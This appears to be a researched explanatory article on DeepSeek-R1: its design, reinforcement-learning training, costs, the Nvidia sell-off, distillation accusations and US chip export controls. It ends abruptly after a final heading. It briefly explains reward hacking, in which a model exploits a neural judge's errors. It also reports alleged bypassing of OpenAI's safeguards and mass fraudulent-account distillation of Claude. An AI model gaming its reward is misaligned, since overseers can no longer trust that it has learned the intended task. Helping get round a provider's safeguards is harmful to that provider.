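# DeepSeek-R1 and the global reaction to its release in January 2025

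## The release of R1 and the fall in Nvidia's shares

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model, a program that writes text by predicting it one fragment at a time. The Chinese company DeepSeek released it on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which means that before it answers, it writes out a long chain of working and can try an approach, check the result and start again. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, had released the first prominent model of this kind, o1, in September 2024. R1 roughly matched o1 on tests of mathematics and programming at a small fraction of the price. It was also open-weight, so anyone could download its parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) and run it on their own machines. On 27 January, Nvidia, whose chips most AI companies use to train and run their models, lost about $589 billion of market value. Disputes followed over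 what R1 had cost, whether DeepSeek had copied American models, whether US limits on chip sales to China were working, and what the Chinese state would do with DeepSeek's success.

DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund. Liang Wenfeng, an engineer born in 1985, set up High-Flyer with two former classmates in 2015 to trade Chinese shares by algorithm. According to a profile in TechCentral, the fund's assets passed 90 billion yuan (more than $12 billion) in 2021, but it later apologised to investors for record losses at some of its products. High-Flyer had also acquired 10,000 Nvidia chips by then, before the American export bans. Liang founded DeepSeek in Hangzhou in July 2023, funded it from High-Flyer's research budget and hired almost entirely from Chinese universities. In a July 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, Liang said the company had no short-term plans to raise outside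 money. An earlier model, V2, had set off a price war among Chinese AI companies that May.

### V3, the model underneath R1

DeepSeek built R1 on V3, a general model it had released in December 2024. V3 had already gone through pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a language model gets most of its knowledge by learning to predict enormous quantities of text. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a pretraining run over 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) that took less than two months on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. It also gives V3's training cost as $5.6 million, a figure that newspapers later attributed to R1.

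V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Most of its layers contain 256 small sub-networks, called experts, plus one shared expert that processes every token. For each token, the layer scores the 256 experts and runs only the eight with the highest scores. Computation grows with the number of parameters used, so V3 needs about one-eighteenth as much as a model that used all 671 billion. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that V3's pretraining took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, based on the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token.

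In designs of this sort, a few experts can end up with most of the traffic while the chips holding the others wait. The usual remedy adds a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, but too strong a penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert a small bias that affects only whether the layer selects it. After every training step, the bias falls for overloaded experts and rises for underused ones.

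The other big saving was in memory. A model uses every earlier token when it generates the next one, and it stores a set of numbers for each to avoid repeating work. In a long text, these numbers fill the chip's memory and limit how many users one chip can serve. V3 stores a compressed version and expands it when needed, a technique DeepSeek had introduced with V2. According to ChinaTalk, this takes 5–13% of the memory that the common design requires. It needs extra arithmetic, but that seems worthwhile for a model that writes thousands of tokens of working before each answer.

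### How DeepSeek trained R1

In reinforcement learning, a model tries answers and an algorithm adjusts it towards those that earn a reward. DeepSeek's researchers first applied this to V3's base model, without giving it worked solutions to imitate, and called the result R1-Zero. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the procedure.

The researchers told the model to put its working between one pair of markers and its answer between another, and deliberately gave it no advice on how to reason. The model then produced 16 answers to each question, and simple rules scored them. Answers received an accuracy reward if they matched the known solution or, for programs, passed a set of tests. They received a format reward if they kept the working inside its markers. The team avoided using a neural network as the judge because a model in training tends to find and exploit the judge's mistakes, a problem known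 as reward hacking.

DeepSeek limited its reasoning questions to ones with checkable answers. They included about 26,000 mathematics problems, 17,000 programming contest problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs, which are hard to check automatically.

The algorithm then compares each answer with the others in its group. If the rewards are $r_1, \dots, r_{16}$, the "advantage" of answer $i$ is

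$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Suppose that 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn a reward of 1, the other 12 earn 0, and format doesn't affect the reward. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each right answer scores (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73 and each wrong one (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The update makes the tokens of the right answers more probable and those of the wrong answers less probable. To keep the model from changing too abruptly, the method caps how much credit one update can get for changing an answer's probability and penalizes drifting too far from a reference copy of the model.

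On a harder question, where only one answer in 16 is right, that answer scores about +3.9, so training reinforces rare successes more strongly. If all 16 are wrong, they get the same score and the model learns nothing from the question. This is one reason V3's quality mattered so much. Epoch AI argues that most of the difficulty in making such training work is having a good, cheap base model, since a weak model would hardly ever earn a reward.

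Using the group average also saves computation, because the older standard method trains a second network, typically as large as the first, to estimate how well an answer is going. In a smaller experiment, DeepSeek's researchers found that the older method could nearly match theirs on mathematics, but only after careful tuning.

R1-Zero's average accuracy on AIME 2024, a hard American mathematics contest for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training (the first version of the paper, in January, gave the final figure as 71.0%). Its answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it began to go back over its own steps and try alternatives, which nobody had programmed it to do. In one example, the model breaks off from an equation to write, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here."

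R1-Zero's working was hard to read, however, and often mixed languages. To turn it into a product DeepSeek went back to V3's base model and trained it again in four stages:

1. The team fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand examples of clear, long-form reasoning. Many began as correct R1-Zero answers, which V3 and human annotators then rewrote in a more conversational style.
2. It ran reinforcement learning on reasoning problems again, with an added reward for staying in one language. This slightly lowered performance, and DeepSeek accepted the loss for the sake of readability.
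3. It had the resulting model answer many more questions, kept about 600,000 correct and readable solutions, added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions and other general tasks, and fine-tuned the base model afresh on all 800,000.
4. A last round of reinforcement learning combined the rule-based rewards with neural networks that judged helpfulness and harmlessness.

The finished R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, slightly above R1-Zero's 77.9%. The later training stages therefore did little for contest mathematics and mainly made the model's output readable and the model useful for other tasks. In its paper, DeepSeek warns against taking R1's conversational first-person reasoning as a sign of human-like intelligence, since the company had engineered that style for its users.

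DeepSeek also used the 800,000 examples to train six smaller models based on Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. Training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model is called distillation. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters reached 72.6% on AIME through distillation alone, while a Qwen model of the same size reached 47.0% after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

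### Scores, licence and price

*DeepSeek-R1* compares R1 with OpenAI's o1. It uses the o1 scores that OpenAI reported, because DeepSeek had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China.

| Test | What it measures | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Contest mathematics | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500 | Mathematics problems | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 71.5% | 75.7% |
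| Codeforces | Programming contests (rating) | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing real software | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| Aider Polyglot | Editing code in several languages | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 30.1% | 47.0% |

R1's lead on AIME is negligible, because the contest has 30 problems and 0.6 percentage points is about a fifth of one problem. DeepSeek gave scores for both models on 11 measures, and by Epoch AI's count o1 was ahead on six. Epoch AI suspects that o1 was somewhat better overall, since laboratories tend to publish favorable comparisons, but judges the two comparable for most uses. The clearest gap is in factual recall.

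R1 and OpenAI's o1 differed far more in their terms of release than in their scores. DeepSeek (2025) released R1 under the MIT licence, a standard software licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the work, and expressly allowed people to distil the model. It did not release the training data. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens of output, while OpenAI's *o1* page lists a price of $60, about 27 times as much.

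Epoch AI attributes most of the price difference between DeepSeek and OpenAI to profit margins, with DeepSeek selling close to cost and OpenAI far above it, although R1 may also have been somewhat cheaper to run. On that account, R1 mainly threatened the profits of companies that sell access to models and was less obviously a threat to Nvidia, which sells them chips.

R1 also let users see how it reached an answer. Geopolitechs' *DeepSeek Launches Next-Generation Model on Par with OpenAI-o1 Official Version* describes how developers could retrieve the model's full chain of thought, which OpenAI kept internal for o1. Other laboratories could therefore collect R1's reasoning and train their own models on it. Given how well distillation had worked, Epoch AI thought companies such as OpenAI might be hiding their models' reasoning to prevent this.

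### The week to 27 January

Investors did not react immediately. US markets were closed for a holiday on the Monday of the release, and AI shares rallied that Wednesday after President Trump announced Stargate, a private plan to invest $500 billion in AI infrastructure.

DeepSeek had released its free app on 10 January. It was number 31 in the US App Store a couple of days before it reached first place on Sunday 26 January, according to Economy Middle East. By Monday, Reuters and other news agencies had reported that the Chinese app had overtaken ChatGPT (*Chinese AI startup DeepSeek overtakes ChatGPT on Apple App Store*, 2025).

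Nvidia's shares closed at $142.62 on Friday 24 January (California Insider, *Nvidia Loses Nearly $600 Billion in Biggest Single-Day Market Loss in History*) and at about $118.50 on Monday 27 January, a fall of 17%. The Edge Singapore puts the loss in market value at $589 billion, while other reports give $593 billion. It was the largest one-day loss for any company in US stock market history, more than twice the previous record of $279 billion, which Nvidia had set the previous September. Nvidia had gained nearly $3 trillion in value over the preceding three years, according to Fortune (2025), so the one-day loss erased about a fifth of that gain.

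Shares in the chip companies Marvell and Broadcom fell about as sharply as Nvidia's, closing down 19.1% and 17.4%, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*. The main index of US-listed chip shares lost 9.2%, its worst day since March 2020, and the Nasdaq index fell 3.1%. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, fell 7%. Buyers of AI chips lost much less than the sellers, with Alphabet, Google's parent company, down 4.2% and Microsoft down 2.1%.

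V3's cost table had been public for a month and the R1 paper for a week when Nvidia's shares fell. The app's sudden popularity probably made investors pay attention to them, though nobody can infer a single motive from one day's trading.

### Two readings of the fall

Investors sold because they reasoned that if DeepSeek could train a first-rate model on so few chips, the world would need fewer of them. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap*, V3 took 2.8 million GPU hours to train (one GPU hour is one AI chip running for one hour), while the largest version of Meta's Llama 3 took 30.8 million, eleven times as many. Brian Jacobsen, chief economist at Annex Wealth Management, said that if DeepSeek really was a better product, it could mean "less demand for chips", as well as fewer power stations and large data centres.

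The opposing argument dates from 1865, when the English economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's consumption of coal, because people found so many new uses for cheaper power. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, invoked Jevons on social media as the sell-off began. If the cost of an AI model's answer falls to a tenth, total spending rises only if people want more than ten times as many answers. That condition held for coal for a long time, but it doesn't hold for everything, and in January 2025 nobody knew whether it would hold for AI.

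In its own defence, Nvidia praised R1 as an example of "test-time scaling", meaning better results through more computation when answering, and said that running such models takes large numbers of its chips. Nvidia had an interest in saying so, but R1's design supports the claim, because a model that writes thousands of tokens of working uses far more computation per question than one that replies at once. DeepSeek's own demand for chips also supports it. Liang said in 2024 that the company was not seeking investors because its obstacle was the ban on shipments of advanced chips, not money.

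Later events counted against the sellers' theory. In late June 2025, TechCentral reported in a headline that Nvidia was approaching a value of $4 trillion, up from roughly $3.5 trillion before the fall, so anyone who kept their shares had recovered the loss within five months. Nvidia's value passed $4 trillion in July and $5 trillion in October. Its customers also kept buying. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together made about $410 billion in capital investments in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware in 2026. Their plans for 2026, as Fortune reported that October, came to as much as $740 billion. Not all of this money pays for AI chips, but the spending is very hard to reconcile with lower demand for them.

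The evidence for the Jevons argument is weaker than the evidence that the sellers were wrong. Spending rose after AI became cheaper, which is consistent with the argument, but these companies were already expanding quickly and might have spent just as much without DeepSeek. Their capital spending also relies on forecasts of demand, which can be wrong. Chip shares fell steeply again in the autumn of 2026, and the main index lost a quarter of its value over October and November, 24/7 Wall St. reported that December. This time, according to Reuters, investors were worried about how companies were financing construction and whether it would be profitable.

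## What R1 cost and whether it was copied

The $5.6 million that newspapers attributed to R1 covered only V3. DeepSeek gave no cost for R1's own training until 17 September 2025, when Nature published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The cost appears in the paper's supplement.

### How DeepSeek arrived at its figures

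DeepSeek calculated the cost of each training stage by multiplying the hours its H800 chips spent on it by $2, the hourly rent it assumed for each chip. The first three rows below come from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* and the other three from the later version of *DeepSeek-R1*.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
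| V3: final training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: training R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: generating training examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: training R1 itself | 41,000 | $82,000 |

Training V3 took 2.788 million chip hours and cost $5.576 million. R1 added 147,000 chip hours and $294,000, about a twentieth as much. The R1 hours are consistent with the rest of DeepSeek's description, in which 512 chips ran for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero, or 101,000 chip hours, and for about 80 hours to train R1. Together, V3 and R1 cost $5.87 million in chip time.

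The smaller number was then mistaken for the model's full cost. The subtitle of Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, a reprint of Nature's news story, says DeepSeek made the model for $300,000, although the article explains that V3 had already cost about $6 million.

Both totals leave a lot out. Right after giving the V3 figure, the DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report says that it excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The table has no row for salaries. V3's final training also used the outputs of an early R1-type model, and the cost of making that model isn't counted either. The R1 total covers only the later H800 hours and excludes DeepSeek's first trials of the method, which used a 30-billion-parameter model and older A100 chips.

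Bank of America called the $5.58 million claim "misleading" because of these omissions, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. That is a fair criticism of the headlines, but it is harsh on DeepSeek, which had stated the omissions itself.

### Is the V3 figure plausible?

Some people suspected that DeepSeek had used far more computing than it admitted. Epoch AI tested this by working out how hard the chips would have had to work. V3's pretraining needed about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. An H800 can perform about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at the low precision DeepSeek used, and DeepSeek had 2,048 of them running for about 55 days, or 55 × 86,400 seconds. The share of the chips' capacity that went into useful work was therefore

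$$\frac{3.3 \times 10^{24}}{2{,}048 \times 1.5 \times 10^{15} \times 55 \times 86{,}400} \approx 0.23$$

If DeepSeek had hidden most of its chip hours, this share would probably be implausibly high. It is 23%, which is on the low side, and Epoch AI was more puzzled that the run had cost so much. It attributed the high cost to traffic between chips. V3 sends each token to eight experts, most of them on different chips, and on pessimistic assumptions the first leg of that traffic alone would have taken 11 days. DeepSeek's engineers had to avoid much of this delay by moving data while the chips were calculating.

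Sceptics also pointed out that Meta's Llama 3 70B took about twice as much computing power to train as V3 and performs considerably worse. Epoch AI attributed the difference to V3's better design and found no evidence that DeepSeek had underreported its costs.

The calculation shows that the stated hours were enough for the stated job, but not that DeepSeek described the job correctly. As Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pointed out in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, anyone who downloads a model can count its parameters but not the tokens used to train it. Still, if DeepSeek had used twice as many tokens in the same number of hours, its chips would have had to run at about 45% of capacity, which seems unlikely given the traffic problem. A large understatement would therefore require both the token count and the hours to be false.

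Epoch AI's estimate for R1 was less accurate. In January 2025 it guessed that the extra training had cost about $1 million, more than three times DeepSeek's later figure. It had assumed 1,024 questions per training step with 64 answers each, and warned that this was its biggest uncertainty. DeepSeek used 32 questions with 16 answers each, so it generated 128 times fewer answers per step. The gap between the two cost figures is much smaller than that, so even if the answers were longer than Epoch AI assumed, the chips must have run far less efficiently in this stage than in pretraining.

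### The cost of a run and the spending of a company

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, objected to the headline for a different reason. In *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) call the $6 million figure wrong and compare it to quoting the cost of one part as the cost of the whole product. The figure leaves out development work, such as the several months a team spent on V3's memory-saving technique. Patel and colleagues believe DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Hopper chips, the Nvidia generation that includes the H800, and put its spending on servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million.

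These numbers are consistent with DeepSeek's. A fleet of 50,000 chips provides 1.2 million chip hours a day, so V3's training run would have taken a little over two days of the fleet's time, though this is a simplification because some of the chips were weaker than the H800. A company can spend $1.6 billion on servers and only $5.6 million on one training run because it also needs the servers for experiments, failed runs, other models and serving users.

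American companies' budgets work the same way. The popular comparison between DeepSeek's $6 million and its rivals' billions was misleading because it set the cost of one training run against total spending. Amodei wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that was ahead of V3 in many tests, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. By that comparison, V3 was several times cheaper. On total spending, he guessed that 50,000 Hopper chips would cost about $1 billion and that the biggest American AI companies had two or three times as many.

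The estimate of 50,000 chips is much less certain than the cost of the run. Patel and colleagues refer readers to the chip market model of their firm, SemiAnalysis, for the details, and Amodei treated the number as an unconfirmed report. DeepSeek also shared the chips with High-Flyer, which used some of them for trading. Patel and colleagues thought that DeepSeek had left the computing used for R1 out of the January paper because the figure would reveal more chips than its public account suggested. That now looks doubtful, because the figure DeepSeek later published was 512 chips, a quarter of the cluster that had trained V3, although this figure also comes from DeepSeek.

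### Was V3 unusually cheap?

Amodei accepted the $5.6 million figure and argued that it should not have surprised anyone. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold a year. V3 appeared somewhat less than a year after the American models it was compared with, so matching their quality should have cost a third or a quarter as much. But V3 was weaker, by a factor of two in Amodei's estimate, meaning that the American companies could have reached its level for half of what they spent. Together, the fourfold and twofold reductions imply that V3 should have cost about an eighth as much as the American models.

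Amodei gave no exact cost for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If it cost $30 million, an eightfold reduction would give just under $4 million, and if it cost $50 million, about $6 million. DeepSeek's $5.6 million is within that range.

Both of Amodei's inputs are guesses, though, and the result depends heavily on them. In 2020 his own team estimated that better algorithms cut costs by a factor of only 1.68 a year. At that rate, starting from $30 million, V3 should have cost about $9 million, and DeepSeek would have beaten the trend comfortably. The older rate is probably too low, because it leaves out better hardware and progress has sped up since. Patel and colleagues also cite a fourfold rate. Amodei had something to gain from playing down a competitor, but in the essay he praises V3's engineering and treats V3 as the real innovation, with R1 a cheap addition.

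So there is little reason to doubt that V3's final run cost roughly what DeepSeek said. The remaining dispute is about how many chips DeepSeek and High-Flyer owned and how much they spent on research before the run. DeepSeek gave neither figure in its two papers.

### The accusations of January 2025

If DeepSeek trained its models on answers from OpenAI's models, then another reason R1 was cheap is that OpenAI had already paid for part of the work.

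AI companies routinely distil their own models into smaller ones, and distillation is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI's terms do not allow customers to use its models' output to develop competing models. On 28 January 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, told Fox News that there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled knowledge from OpenAI's models. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of this. Bloomberg reported that in the autumn of 2024 security researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had noticed people extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's service for developers, and believed these people might have links to DeepSeek.

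None of the three published the evidence. That same week, Patel and colleagues wrote that some of DeepSeek's data seemed to come from OpenAI's models, but didn't explain why they thought so. Amodei declined to take a position.

Many people replied that OpenAI had trained its own models on other people's writing without permission. The New York Times had sued OpenAI over this in December 2023, and OpenAI argued that such training is fair use under copyright law. The reply is a reasonable challenge to OpenAI's standing to complain, but it doesn't help establish whether DeepSeek did what OpenAI alleged.

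### DeepSeek's account

DeepSeek answered in the later version of *DeepSeek-R1* that it had pretrained V3 only on ordinary web pages and e-books. Some of the pages contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have absorbed some of their knowledge indirectly. DeepSeek said it had not deliberately added any such material in the last phase of pretraining.

Web pages containing ChatGPT's output might explain why V3 sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT, as TechCrunch reported in December 2024, but deliberate copying would explain it equally well. V3 is very unlikely to have learned to reason like o1 from such pages, because its knowledge ends in July 2024 and OpenAI didn't release o1 until September.

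DeepSeek says the reasoning examples it used for R1 came from its own models. It also told Nature's referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American.

Two other points support DeepSeek. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning, so an ordinary customer could not have collected the part most worth copying. And if DeepSeek's reported scores are accurate, R1-Zero gained most of its skill at contest mathematics during reinforcement learning, which required no text from OpenAI.

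DeepSeek's difficulty accessing o1 from mainland China is a weaker defence against the claim of copying. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from o1 to help train one of Alibaba's models, according to a Reuters investigation carried in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

DeepSeek's denial that R1 had used OpenAI's examples mostly persuaded the referees and other scientists. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, found it as convincing as a publication could make it. Lewis Tunstall of the AI platform Hugging Face, who refereed the paper, couldn't be completely sure it was true, but said other laboratories' replication attempts suggested the method worked well enough without those examples. Subbarao Kambhampati, another referee, said of the algorithms that DeepSeek "basically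 showed its hand", Science News reported in *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*. But DeepSeek did not publish the training data, and without it nobody outside the company can rule out copying.

The most specific accusation about this period came in April 2025, in a report by the US House select committee on China. The committee thought it highly likely that DeepSeek had used distillation. It quoted OpenAI as saying that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its safeguards to obtain reasoning outputs, and had used its models to grade answers and filter training data. If this is true, o1's hidden reasoning was less of an obstacle to distillation than it seemed. The claim about grading also conflicts with DeepSeek's paper, which says V3 did the grading. The committee published OpenAI's conclusions without the account records behind them, so readers cannot check them.

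On the public evidence, R1 probably benefited from OpenAI's models through the web pages in V3's training data, as DeepSeek concedes. Deliberate copying is possible but unproven, and the replications suggest that DeepSeek could have reached R1's results without it.

### Later accusations and later models

Most of the evidence since then concerns other models. In a memo to the House committee on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories. The Taipei Times (2026) reported that the memo was about training the next generation of R1, and that OpenAI had begun raising its concerns privately soon after R1 came out. FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026) also describes copying that continued over the past year.

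Eleven days later, Anthropic made its own accusation in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), saying that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. DeepSeek accounted for 150,000 of these, or about 1%, compared with 3.4 million for Moonshot and more than 13 million for MiniMax, according to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale*.

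Even 150,000 exchanges could be useful, because Anthropic said that DeepSeek's exchanges were aimed at reasoning, and DeepSeek had fine-tuned R1 on only 800,000 examples. But the accusation is about Claude, and Anthropic made it more than a year after R1's release, so it is at best indirect evidence about how DeepSeek made R1.

Several commentators have used the 2026 accusations to reinterpret R1. Just Security, a law and policy journal, concluded from them that China's apparent efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone". That may be right about later models, but anything DeepSeek copied after January 2025 cannot have made V3 or R1 cheaper. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, went further and told the House committee in April 2026 that DeepSeek had created R1 through a distillation attack. Mahmood cited a DeepSeek paper about using external data to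 improve R1. In the R1 paper, DeepSeek admits only that it collected web pages containing OpenAI's answers, which falls well short of an attack.

The US government took up the accusation in 2026. In an April memo, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios named China among the foreign actors running distillation campaigns, ASIS International reported. He argued that these campaigns could produce models that look comparable on selected tests at a fraction of the cost. In September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of distillation on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web. The charge concerned the industry's current practice and added no public evidence about R1.

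Reuters' investigation, published that November, is more useful because it relies on what Chinese organisations wrote themselves. Its reporters reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found that distillation of American models had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. Besides the Shanghai researchers, their examples include teams at Alibaba, who used OpenAI's models to write training material in other languages, and at the delivery company Meituan. None of the examples involves DeepSeek. They make it more believable that a Chinese laboratory would have used OpenAI's outputs in 2024, but they don't show that DeepSeek did.

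People who know the industry disagree about how much distillation matters. One US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. In talks with the US Commerce Department in July 2026, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but they made no firm commitments.

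If the American official is right, blocking distillation should slow Chinese companies down. There was some sign of this in November 2026, when the Chinese company Z.AI missed its planned date for a new flagship model, GLM-5.5. Increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason, according to one anonymous source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This is thin evidence about a single company, and a model with about 3 trillion parameters could be late for many other reasons.

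## What R1 showed about US export controls

The US has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, which gives Chinese companies a strong reason to distil American models. R1 started an argument about whether those restrictions worked. Some people saw a Chinese model that matched o1 as proof that the restrictions had failed, while Dario Amodei concluded that they now mattered even more.

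### The rules and DeepSeek's chips

In October 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports of chips that were very fast at both calculating and exchanging data with other chips, including Nvidia's A100 and the newer H100. Nvidia then made the H800 for China. It calculates about as fast as the H100, but its links to other chips are less than half as fast. Nvidia could sell it legally until October 2023, when BIS stopped using link speed as a criterion. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, has about a seventh of the H100's calculating speed, but its very fast memory makes it better suited to running models than to training them. It was still legal to sell in China when DeepSeek released R1.

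DeepSeek had chips from all of these periods. High-Flyer's original 10,000 were A100s bought before the first restrictions. Amodei thought the H800s used to train V3 and R1 had probably shipped before the 2023 ban. He also believed, based on SemiAnalysis's reporting, that the company had H20s and some H100s. Any H100s must have been smuggled, because the US had restricted them from the start. Nvidia said DeepSeek's work fully complied with the controls.

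DeepSeek trained R1 on a type of chip that the 2022 rule had allowed, so R1's success suggests that the rule was too loose. BIS had already recognised this and tightened it. R1 is much weaker evidence about the stricter rule.

### Amodei's argument for stricter controls

Amodei published his essay on 29 January 2025, two days after Nvidia's shares fell. Many people had taken R1 to mean that advanced chips mattered less than American policy assumed. Amodei replied that when a new technique halves the cost of training a model, companies spend as much as before, or more, to train a better one, because better models are so valuable. He argued that DeepSeek's techniques would therefore help whoever had the most chips.

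Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and that it would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He thought several American companies would have enough chips, but that China would have them only if it could import them, because its own were substantially worse and it might not be able to make enough. In his view, smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade, about the value of DeepSeek's reported stock of chips, but would struggle to hide $10 billion or $100 billion. He concluded that only well-enforced export controls could keep China from getting millions of chips.

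Amodei feared that if the US and China both had such AI, China would direct more of its talent and money to military uses and, with its large industrial base, might take a commanding lead. He thought that if only the US and its allies had it, they could use it to help build still better AI, and their temporary lead might become a lasting one.

Amodei runs a company that competes with DeepSeek and would benefit from limits on DeepSeek's access to chips. Readers can assess his reasoning without trusting him, but it depends on the forecast that the decisive systems will need millions of chips, which nobody could check in January 2025. Export controls also can't stop China from stealing a finished model instead of training one, though China would still need a great many chips to run a stolen model on a large scale.

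He also argued that DeepSeek's mix of chips showed that the controls were working, since otherwise its chips would probably all have been H100s. This is the weakest part of the essay. The controls clearly affected which chips DeepSeek bought, but the H800 calculates about as fast as the H100, so owning H800s is little evidence that the controls had held DeepSeek back.

### The case against the controls

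Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, took the opposite view in Taipei in May 2025, saying, "All in all, the export control was a failure." According to Arab News' *Nvidia CEO Huang says US AI chip export controls a 'failure'* (2025), he said Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market had fallen from nearly 95% to 50% since the start of Joe Biden's presidency, because companies that couldn't get its chips used the second-best option. He also said the controls had given Chinese chipmakers "the spirit, the energy and the government support" to develop faster. BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO praises Trump move to scrap some AI export curbs* (2025) reports that Huang was criticizing the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden plan to sort the world into three tiers of access to chips, but his figures concern China.

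Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, was just as dismissive of the controls. *China can shrug off U.S. tech controls* (Lim, 2025) reports his view that China could get around them with open-source design and better ways of packaging chips together.

This argument can hold even if Chinese chips aren't yet as good as Nvidia's. A ban gives Chinese chipmakers customers they would otherwise have lost to Nvidia, and those customers bring money and practice. Engineers who are short of chips also learn to do more with each one. If both effects are strong enough, the US gives up a large market and only delays the point at which China no longer needs American chips.

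Huang wanted to sell chips in China and Ren wanted to replace them, so neither was a neutral judge. Liu Dingding, a Chinese industry analyst, made a similar case in the state-run Global Times in December 2026. He said US restrictions had prompted many Chinese companies to rethink how they run AI models, and that Chinese substitutes had become fully viable (Chu, 2026, *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*). Analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence, who have less of a stake, agreed that Chinese companies had taken a leaner path than American ones, but thought it too early to know which would do better (ChinaTechNews, 2026, *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*).

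### Did scarcity make DeepSeek efficient?

Liang said in July 2024 that DeepSeek's problem was chip bans, not money. This supports the case for export controls, because the head of the company was saying that they hurt it. But it also weakens Amodei's claim that DeepSeek was not substantially more constrained than its American rivals. The bans also did not stop DeepSeek from matching o1 six months later.

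Liang's other answers in that interview, as ChinaTalk translated them, give some support to the idea that scarcity encouraged efficiency. He estimated that Chinese companies needed up to four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones for the same result, with a factor of two from model design and training methods and another from how well they used data. He said DeepSeek worked on new designs because it wanted stronger models from limited resources. The clearest example is its work on managing traffic between the H800 chips used for V3, which had slow links because of the 2022 rule.

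According to Liang, V3's memory-saving technique began when a young researcher reviewed how the standard design had evolved and decided to try an alternative. Companies with plenty of chips look for such savings too, and Amodei wrote that every leading AI company regularly finds some. So the controls probably explain part of DeepSeek's work on communication between chips, but much less of its model design.

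Even if the chip shortage did a lot to make DeepSeek more efficient, that would not settle whether the controls backfired. DeepSeek published its methods, so American companies could apply them to far larger numbers of chips. The controls would have backfired only if the shortage led Chinese companies to learn something their rivals couldn't copy, or helped Chinese chipmakers catch up.

### Nvidia's sales to China after R1

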